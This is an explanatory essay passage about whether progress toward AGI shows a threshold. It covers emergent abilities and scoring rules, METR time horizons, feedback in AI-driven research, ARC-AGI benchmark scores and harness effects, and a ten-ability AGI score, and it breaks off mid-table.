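These cases attracted attention because nobody could have predicted them by extending the curve for smaller models. Many abilities are not emergent in this sense. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that some improve smoothly with scale, some get worse, and others never rise above chance.

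Wei and colleagues also listed how much training computation each ability needed. Their 22 figures range from about 9 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, for adding eight-digit numbers with written working, to 2.5 × 10²⁴, for the test of word meanings. The largest is about 28,000 times the smallest. However, 15 of the 22 lie between 1.3 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³, which looks a little like a common threshold.

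The figures probably cluster mainly because of which models existed. In ten of the fifteen cases, the figure is the size of the largest model in its family, so the ability could have appeared anywhere between that model and the next smaller one. Three of the fifteen cases are also versions of one benchmark, MMLU. The same ability could appear at different sizes in different families. For example, GPT-3 managed sums at 13 billion parameters that Google's LaMDA managed only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and that better training data might lower it.

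### What the scoring rule does

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Their starting point is the formula behind Goldfeder and colleagues' argument against language models: if mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets all L steps right with probability p^L. For a ten-step answer, this gives:

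| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Single-step accuracy rises by about a quarter from the first row to the last, but the share of perfect answers rises from one in nine to nine in ten. Researchers who see only the second column may think the model has suddenly learned something. Real mistakes are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but this formula's curves look much like the published ones.

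Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect. A model that gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.49 scores 0, and one that gives it 0.51 scores 1. The *Brier score*, which here is the squared distance between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues gave four sizes of GPT-3 two kinds of arithmetic problem, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Performance seemed to jump as model size increased when only a perfect answer counted, but it improved smoothly when they rescored the same answers by how many digits needed correcting. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right slightly more often than chance. A short test easily misses this, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions. The spacing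 of the models also matters, because the two largest had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and a gradual rise across that 26-fold gap would look like a leap.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a point for the right choice. That figure would mean little if most of the tests used those rules anyway. Stronger evidence comes from LaMDA, whose jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by scoring the networks more harshly.

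The experiments don't establish the larger conclusion in an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, which ran under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". To forecast an ability from its smooth curve, researchers need a way to give partial credit for it, and they can't have one for a task that nobody has thought of testing. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that models' predictions of the right answer were improving on six BIG-Bench tasks while their scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't tell from this improvement how large a model would have to be for its scores to start rising.

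### The vertical axis

Whether a graph shows a jump can also depend on the scale of its axis. For example, four models might have a 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 chance of getting each of ten steps right. They would get all ten right 0.01%, 0.6%, 11% and 60% of the time. On an ordinary axis, the first two points are close to zero and the last is far above the others, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, progress appears to slow down, because the first improvement multiplies the success rate by 58, the second by 18 and the third by less than 6.

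Both graphs are accurate. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model will care about the rise from 11% to 60%, while someone trying to predict the next model might learn more from the logarithmic graph. Neither axis is more natural than the other, so a bend that appears on only one of them is weak evidence of a change in the model.

### When only a perfect answer will do

Whether partial credit is the better measure depends on the task. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account, and a program with one bad line may not run at all. For a customer who needs a perfect answer, the sudden rise in perfect answers is real even if nothing changed suddenly inside the model. But a translation with one clumsy sentence is still useful, so partial credit describes its value better.

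Even when a job counts as a success only if every step is right, the accuracy a model needs on each step depends on the job's length. To succeed half the time, it must get 93.3% of steps right on a ten-step job, 99.3% on a hundred-step job and 99.93% on a thousand-step job, assuming it can't correct its mistakes. A steadily improving model would therefore seem to become competent in separate jumps, first at short jobs and later at long ones. When each jump comes depends on how the job is defined, as one would expect from the relational view.

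### Jumps that remain

Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by *training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than by size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on twelve sets of tasks, whatever their size. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the sets, but on the other four they were no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually.

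The closest thing in this research to a shared threshold is a loss of 2.2, where four tests start to improve. But the tests are really two pairs. MMLU is paired with C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart, and the arithmetic problems in GSM8K are paired with their Chinese translation. For the exams, the change at 2.2 remained when Du and colleagues used the Brier score or the probability of the right answer. They did not report such a check for the arithmetic, where only an exact answer counted. Scores on the tests also rose gradually rather than in a jump as the loss fell below 2.2.

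The value 2.2 has no general meaning, because loss depends on the training text and how developers divide it into pieces. Different abilities can also appear at different losses. In a small artificial recall task, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that models of nearly all sizes made one sudden improvement at a loss of around 0.065 and a closely related one at just over 0.1.

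Chance also affects where a jump appears. Developers fill a model with random numbers before training, and different starting numbers can lead to different results. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of different sets of starting numbers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had mostly learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. The groups remained under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them.

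The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. Suppose successful models score 90% and failed ones 0%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises evenly from 9% to 81%. But a laboratory that trains one model at each size might see scores of 0%, 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and report that the ability emerges at the fourth size. Another might see 0%, 90%, 0%, 90% and 90%. Researchers usually train only one model of each size because large models are so expensive.

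Zhao and colleagues did find one sharp boundary. No model with fewer than three layers learned to add longer numbers, and some with three layers did. So a skill can require a minimum size, but that minimum may be well below the size at which most models acquire the skill. They also partly reset a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times, retraining it each time on text that included some MMLU questions. The retrained models also fell into two groups, but the ones that failed hadn't learned to answer in multiple-choice form, which is a much smaller gap than lacking the knowledge the exam is supposed to test.

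The jumps can result from a change inside the model. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten copies of each of five small models through training. One task was to continue a string of text that the model had already seen once. The ability appeared abruptly, at different times in different copies, and earlier on average in larger models. It appeared when parts of the model called attention heads, which determine what earlier text the model uses, settled into a pattern suited to copying. When the researchers put the later pattern into an earlier version of the same model, that version could mostly do the task too.

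Some abilities therefore do appear suddenly, and not because of how they are scored. But the pattern for copying text solves that one task. A large model's smooth average improvement could consist of thousands of such small jumps at different moments. A threshold for general intelligence would require many of them to happen together, and none of these experiments found that.

### Passing through the human range

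The threshold might instead show up as a break in overall progress when systems reach human level. The Epoch Capabilities Index does have a break. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, estimates that the best score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024, at around 15 points a year compared with about 8 before. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The score started rising faster, but it didn't jump. The index also doesn't mark human level, so the change can't be evidence that systems were crossing it.

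METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task can take those people before the model fails it half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

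METR's time horizons for AI models lie much closer to a straight line on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one, though the logarithmic line has become steeper. On a linear axis, the horizons appear to jump dramatically in 2026. If 16 hours is 16 centimetres high, GPT-4 is at about half a millimetre, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one centimetre and Claude Opus 4.5 at just over five. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

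METR's current tasks can't reliably measure the latest models. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable because too few of the tasks are hard enough for such models to fail. The measurements therefore can't show whether progress has sped up, slowed down or jumped since models passed that level.

A time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in any minute of a task. If it completes 16-hour tasks 50% of the time, it will complete tasks of about five hours 80% of the time and tasks of about 14 minutes 99% of the time. METR reasonably chose the 50% mark as a convenient point for comparing models, rather than finding it in the data.

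Games offer a longer record because programs have passed through the whole range of human skill. In 1967 the program Mac Hack began playing in human chess tournaments at the level of a weak club player. Thirty years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go programs also spent decades at amateur level, but AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, five months later. AlphaZero later went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours of training. How long a program takes to cross the human range therefore depends partly on whether one counts the years of research or only the training time.

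Chess ratings show how steady progress can produce a dramatic event. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points in a match, one with an equal rating can expect 50%, and one rated 400 points higher can expect 91%. A program that gained 50 points every year would take 16 years to get from 9% to 91% against a champion whose strength stayed the same. Its first match win would make the news, but it would have gained the same 50 points that year as in any other. It would also keep improving afterwards, as chess programs did after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

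### A threshold in AI research itself

Another kind of threshold depends on what AI systems do to the speed of AI research. Suppose an improvement to a system helps researchers to make a further improvement 0.8 times as large, which helps them to make another 0.8 times as large as that, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

times the first improvement. If each gain produces 1.1 times as much again, every gain is larger than the last and the total has no limit. The boundary is at exactly 1, just as an epidemic spreads if each patient infects more than one other person and dies out if each infects fewer. Nobody chose that number.

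Gains can grow without limit and still grow slowly. If each gain is 1.1 times the one before, ten rounds add up to about 16 times the first gain, but those rounds could take ten weeks or ten years. One improvement also doesn't prove that a system has crossed the boundary. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the effect to continue along a sequence of systems, each of which makes the next improvement larger or less resource-intensive.

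Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the boundary in terms of three quantities that researchers could measure. The first is how strongly research effort improves *algorithmic efficiency*, which is higher when reaching a given capability takes less computation. The second is how strongly efficiency raises capability, and the third is how strongly capability adds to research effort. If the product of the three is greater than 1, progress in efficiency accelerates even without more staff or computing power. The units of capability cancel out of that product, so this threshold, unlike a jump in a test score, doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability.

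People could therefore find this threshold, but it isn't a threshold for general intelligence. The capability in the formula only has to be useful for AI research, so a system could cross the threshold while remaining poor at law, nursing or running a shop. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even such a machine might not, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them.

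Whether a laboratory crosses the threshold also depends on its computing hardware. Testing a research idea takes chips, so the same model might push a well-equipped laboratory over the threshold while leaving a poorer one below it. A laboratory can also fall back below it. Suppose that training consists of two stages with equal costs and that AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second stage's cost by 90% reduces the total by 45%, but even making that stage free would reduce the total by only half. The first stage then limits all further progress, and the acceleration that looked endless stops. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

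### How close the feedback was in 2026

In a rough estimate from published data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have been tripling about every year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. If each point raised research effort by about 15%, that gain would roughly double effort, and the process could sustain itself.

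The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude multiplies their productivity by four. That works out at a 9% productivity gain per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high. In the simple series above, each gain would produce a little under 0.6 of a further gain. The feedback would die out, but every outside improvement would still end up about 2.3 times as large.

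The researchers stress that this estimate is fragile. The 9% is an average over 16 points, so it could hide a recent rise. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the latest rate would be about 19% per point, which is above the line. The line could also be lower. The researchers cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that would put the line at about 7% per point, below the staff's figure of 9%. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

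The measures that AI companies have published themselves have all risen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September, an Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

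OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and, according to Help Net Security, had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

These figures show that researchers use AI for much more of their work, but not how much faster the research goes. If writing code took 40% of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would make the whole job only 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI's hundredfold increase is in the company's inputs rather than its output. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more direct. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from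 2025. They also note that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

Forecasts vary partly because they concern different events. In a METR survey of August 2025, the median estimate of the chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right, since a system might build its successor unaided but take as long as people would have.

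A controlled trial could measure the missing quantity better than any of these reports. A laboratory could give a new model to randomly chosen research teams, leave the rest with the old one, and compare how much progress each group made with the same number of chips.

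## The ARC-AGI tests of learning something new

Exams, chess ratings and time horizons measure what a system can do after training, which may have included practice on the tested tasks. François Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this makes skill a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by programming in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited practice.

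His extreme example is a program that stores the right action for a huge number of situations in a video game and looks up the nearest match for any new one. It could play superbly and still be useless at any other game. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. High skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs, because nobody is born knowing chess, so a good player must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other things.

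### Skill for a given amount of practice

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a chosen scope of tasks. Without some of its weights, his formula gives a system that reaches a fixed level of skill on a task a score of

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

and averages these scores over the scope. Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest program that works in practice fails in the test. Suppose two systems reach the same skill and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 90 units of experience and the other needs 10. Their denominators are 100 and 20, so the quicker learner counts as five times as intelligent on that task.

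Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real system, because the units come from the same theory of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter's measure. Unlike them, Chollet does not want an absolute scale. He writes that general intelligence "is not a binary property" and that the value of one scope over another is subjective. He considers humans highly specialised too. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. He chose human tasks as the scope because he thinks they are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. Chollet, who designed the best-known tests of progress towards AGI, therefore accepts much of the relational view. Someone has to choose the tasks for his measure, as for the speed of learning that LeCun favours.

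### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, as a test that nobody could practise for. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue shape. If it moves down in one example and right in another, the rule can't be "move down". The solver has to draw the whole answer, and one wrong square makes the answer wrong.

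The puzzles use no words and no pictures of real things. They assume only what some psychologists think humans know from birth, such as that objects persist, that agents have goals, and how to count a few things. People wrote most of the 1,000 puzzles individually, so that nobody could solve them all by reconstructing a program that generated them. Chollet warned that the puzzles might still have shortcuts, and that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict anything outside the test.

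The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or steps. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people spend about 300 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 30 on each of the originals. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains that at least two people had to solve each puzzle within two attempts, and that AI systems also get two attempts.

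ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and makes one move at a time, with no instructions or stated goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover what the guards do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful person needs h actions on a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)², with a limit on the credit for beating the person. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The foundation stops the attempt at five times as many, so an AI that needs more actions than that gets nothing. Steady improvement can therefore look sudden, as it did with the all-or-nothing scoring of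 arithmetic.

### How the scores rose

The foundation labels a score "verified" if it has tested the system itself, usually on "semi-private" tasks. It does not publish these tasks, but it has to send them to the companies' computers, so there is a small risk of leaks. The contest entries in the table ran on fully private tasks.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first contest | About 20% |
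| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 75.7% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best verified score | 3.0% |
| | 2025 | Winner of that year's contest | 24% |
| | July 2026 | Best verified score | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

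ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* also reports 87.5% for o3 with 172 times as much computation. Simon Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* notes that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. If cost rose in proportion to computation, the more powerful setting cost nearly $2,900 a puzzle. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90% on both puzzle tests at a negligible cost per task.

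### One model, two scores

In September the foundation published a second score for Astra, 99.9%, on the same ARC-AGI-3 games. The two scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries information from one move to the next. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both scores on 28 October.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. Between moves the model keeps the notes it chooses to write, but not the reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own developer designed. It preserves the hidden reasoning and, when the record grows too long, condenses it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for different amounts of reasoning, including these:

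| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in one harness than at full effort in the other.

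OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

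Neither harness reproduces the conditions of the human test. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning gives it a handicap the human testers didn't have. But the human testers had no scratch pad, while Astra could write itself notes in the Standard harness.

In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that general settings available to every customer are fair, while harnesses built for the test are not. The distinction is reasonable, as results with a harness from Duke University show. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with the harness on a variant of one game, but scored 0% with or without it on another, because the harness's builders had supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

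The boundary between the model and its harness moves over time, though. The foundation expects companies to build the best ideas from harnesses into their products. For example, people used to prompt models to reason step by step, and OpenAI later built that into o1.

Astra's score depends on the harness, much as a person's score on an arithmetic test depends on whether they may use paper. But the harness doesn't explain the whole gap between Astra and Sol. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. With reasoning kept and old material condensed, Astra scored nearly 100%, while Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra was well ahead in both cases, which is some support for the independence claim.

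Sol and Opus 5 are harder to rank because their scores, 38.3% and 30.2%, came from different harnesses and different games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the vendor's own harness took Opus 5 almost to the maximum score, but this result is unverified. If it held on games the harness's builders had never seen, the gap between Opus 5 and Astra would mostly come from the software around the models.

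### When nobody can think of an easy task

Chollet's practical criterion for AGI is that it has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The ARC tests follow this idea, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". An advantage of the criterion is that a sceptic can refute a claim of AGI by producing one such task.

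It also requires deciding what counts as easy, and for whom. The foundation tried each ARC-AGI-3 game on ten members of the public in San Francisco and considered it only if at least two of them finished every level. So the statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. Alberto writes that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. If that estimate is right, Astra has probably outscored the average tester even with the Standard harness.

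The foundation has also changed the human standard. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the standard was originally the second-best of ten players, and Opus 4.6 was in third place with 0.25%. By April the standard was roughly the median of those who finished a level, and Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. The easier standard can't be the only reason the scores changed, because GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. Differences this small hardly matter, but the change of standard shows that someone had to choose what "human level" meant.

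What people find easy also depends on the period. Chollet notes that ARC puzzles resemble Raven's matrices. Scores on fluid intelligence tests of this kind rose greatly during the twentieth century, so puzzles that San Franciscans find easy today might have been too hard for many of their great-grandparents. Luria's villagers, who saw a coin and a moon where schooled people saw two circles, might not have accepted the task. Chollet tried to avoid this problem by relying on inborn knowledge, but he concedes that psychologists have not settled what that knowledge is.

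Chollet's criterion also compares machines with people in only one direction, by testing whether machines can do everything that people find easy. People could never pass the reverse test, because multiplying ten-digit numbers would always be easy for machines and hard for people. The criterion measures something reasonable to want to know, but it is a moving comparison more than a threshold, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". It would stop moving only if machines could do whatever people of any period found easy. If physical tasks count, robots that can't tidy an unfamiliar kitchen would still fail.

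ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Children innovate easily, as the twins did with their cows and bows, but few people can improve an AI system. A test of self-improvement would therefore no longer measure AI against what almost anyone can do.

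The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it also has to specify which resources count toward efficiency. In its most efficient run, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did worse on cost. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while a human tester earned about $18 for each game won. Action counts also leave out everything a model learned in training, which Chollet's 2019 formula includes in its denominator.

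### Better learners or better preparation

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3's result, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. Models may have become better at learning new things, or developers may have become quicker at preparing them for each kind of test. Chollet had anticipated both possibilities. In 2024 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memorisation. In Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, published before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose, he said that any rapid improvement on that test would be real progress towards AGI.

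Several observations favour better learning. Models that don't reason before they answer still do badly on ARC-AGI-1 despite years of growth in data and computation, so more training of the old kind was not enough. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are also deliberately different from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead in July to stronger reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Astra developed its own shorthand for each game's rules, in which "retract10 to2" was one step in a plan. It probably could not have memorised plans for games it had never seen.

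Gemini 3 had also evidently seen a good deal of ARC material before the foundation tested it. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, though the foundation had not told it which number meant which colour. The foundation believes that leading models trained, by accident or design, on enough similar puzzles to weaken the first two tests.

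Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

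Sol scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that drop came from the harness that discarded its reasoning, and part from a scoring rule that gives only a quarter of the credit to a player who wins every level in twice the usual number of moves. The drop looks like further evidence of preparation, because a general learner should have done better on ARC-AGI-3, but these two causes weaken that evidence.

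Small specialised systems show that a high score doesn't require general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data for about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

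A lower cost per task is consistent with both explanations. On ARC-AGI-2, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a task and 54% for a system by the company Poetiq at $30, and Sol later did much better for less. A better learner should need less computation for each puzzle, but practice on millions of similar puzzles would also make each new one cheap, because the developer would have paid for most of the work during training, and the cost per task doesn't include training.

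Both explanations are probably partly right. Preparation seems to account for much of the rise in scores on the two puzzle tests, but Astra's performance on unseen games is hard to explain without some improvement in its ability to learn. That improvement could still be limited to puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

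The first scores on a new kind of test are more informative than later ones, because developers have not yet had time to prepare. ARC Prize could give its next test to models that companies finished before anyone outside the foundation knew the format, and let the models keep their reasoning between moves. If general learning produced the earlier gains, those models should do well from the start.

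## Declaring that AGI has arrived: a score, a claim and a contract

ARC Prize would not call Astra AGI even after a nearly perfect score on its newest test. Anyone who wants to announce AGI needs a way to tell that it has arrived. One group of researchers has proposed a score out of 100, and another has argued that nobody needs an exact threshold. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a contract in which what they owed each other depended on whether AGI had arrived.

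### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* counts a system as AGI once its cognitive abilities are as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his 32 co-authors took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis. The theory places a general factor above broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors use only the broad abilities. They make ten of them worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Their threshold therefore doesn't depend on intelligence being a single capacity, and they write that human cognition is "not a monolithic capability".

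The table shows each score as a percentage of the maximum for that ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
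| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model got any credit for the memory tasks, which include recalling an address that a user mentioned earlier in the day and the plot of a film from last weekend. GPT-5 also got no credit for visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating a shape, but got full marks for calculus. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave official scores for only these two models.

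It is hard to say when a machine with such an uneven profile reaches the human level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Schneider uses the idea to criticise the assumption that AI moves in a line from narrow ability to human level and then beyond. By the time a successor to GPT-5 can remember yesterday's conversation, it might be far better than most people at mathematics.

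GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no change of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5's distance from AGI, however, depends on the weights. If each ability can have between 5% and 15% of the weight, GPT-5's total score can be anywhere from 43.5% to 70.5%.

The score also depends on which abilities are counted. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard list of 16 broad human abilities includes smell, touch and bodily movement, and Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six physical or sensory ones. They said they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". If the six were added and GPT-5 scored zero on them, its total would fall from 57% to 36%. The standard list also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, and merging just those two would instead raise GPT-5's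 total to 61%.

The weights don't affect whether a system reaches 100%, because a weighted average can reach 100% only if every ability does. The threshold therefore depends on which abilities and tests are chosen, and on what earns full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues require more for full marks than their definition suggests. They say 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not merely someone with a college degree. A historian who has forgotten her calculus and can't keep a beat would score below 100%, although few people would deny that she has general intelligence.

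### What an average hides

Below 100%, the method of combining the scores can matter even more than the weights. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. Taking the minimum counts only the lowest score.

| | Nine abilities at 80%, one at 0% | All ten at 70% | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 72% | 70% | 57% |
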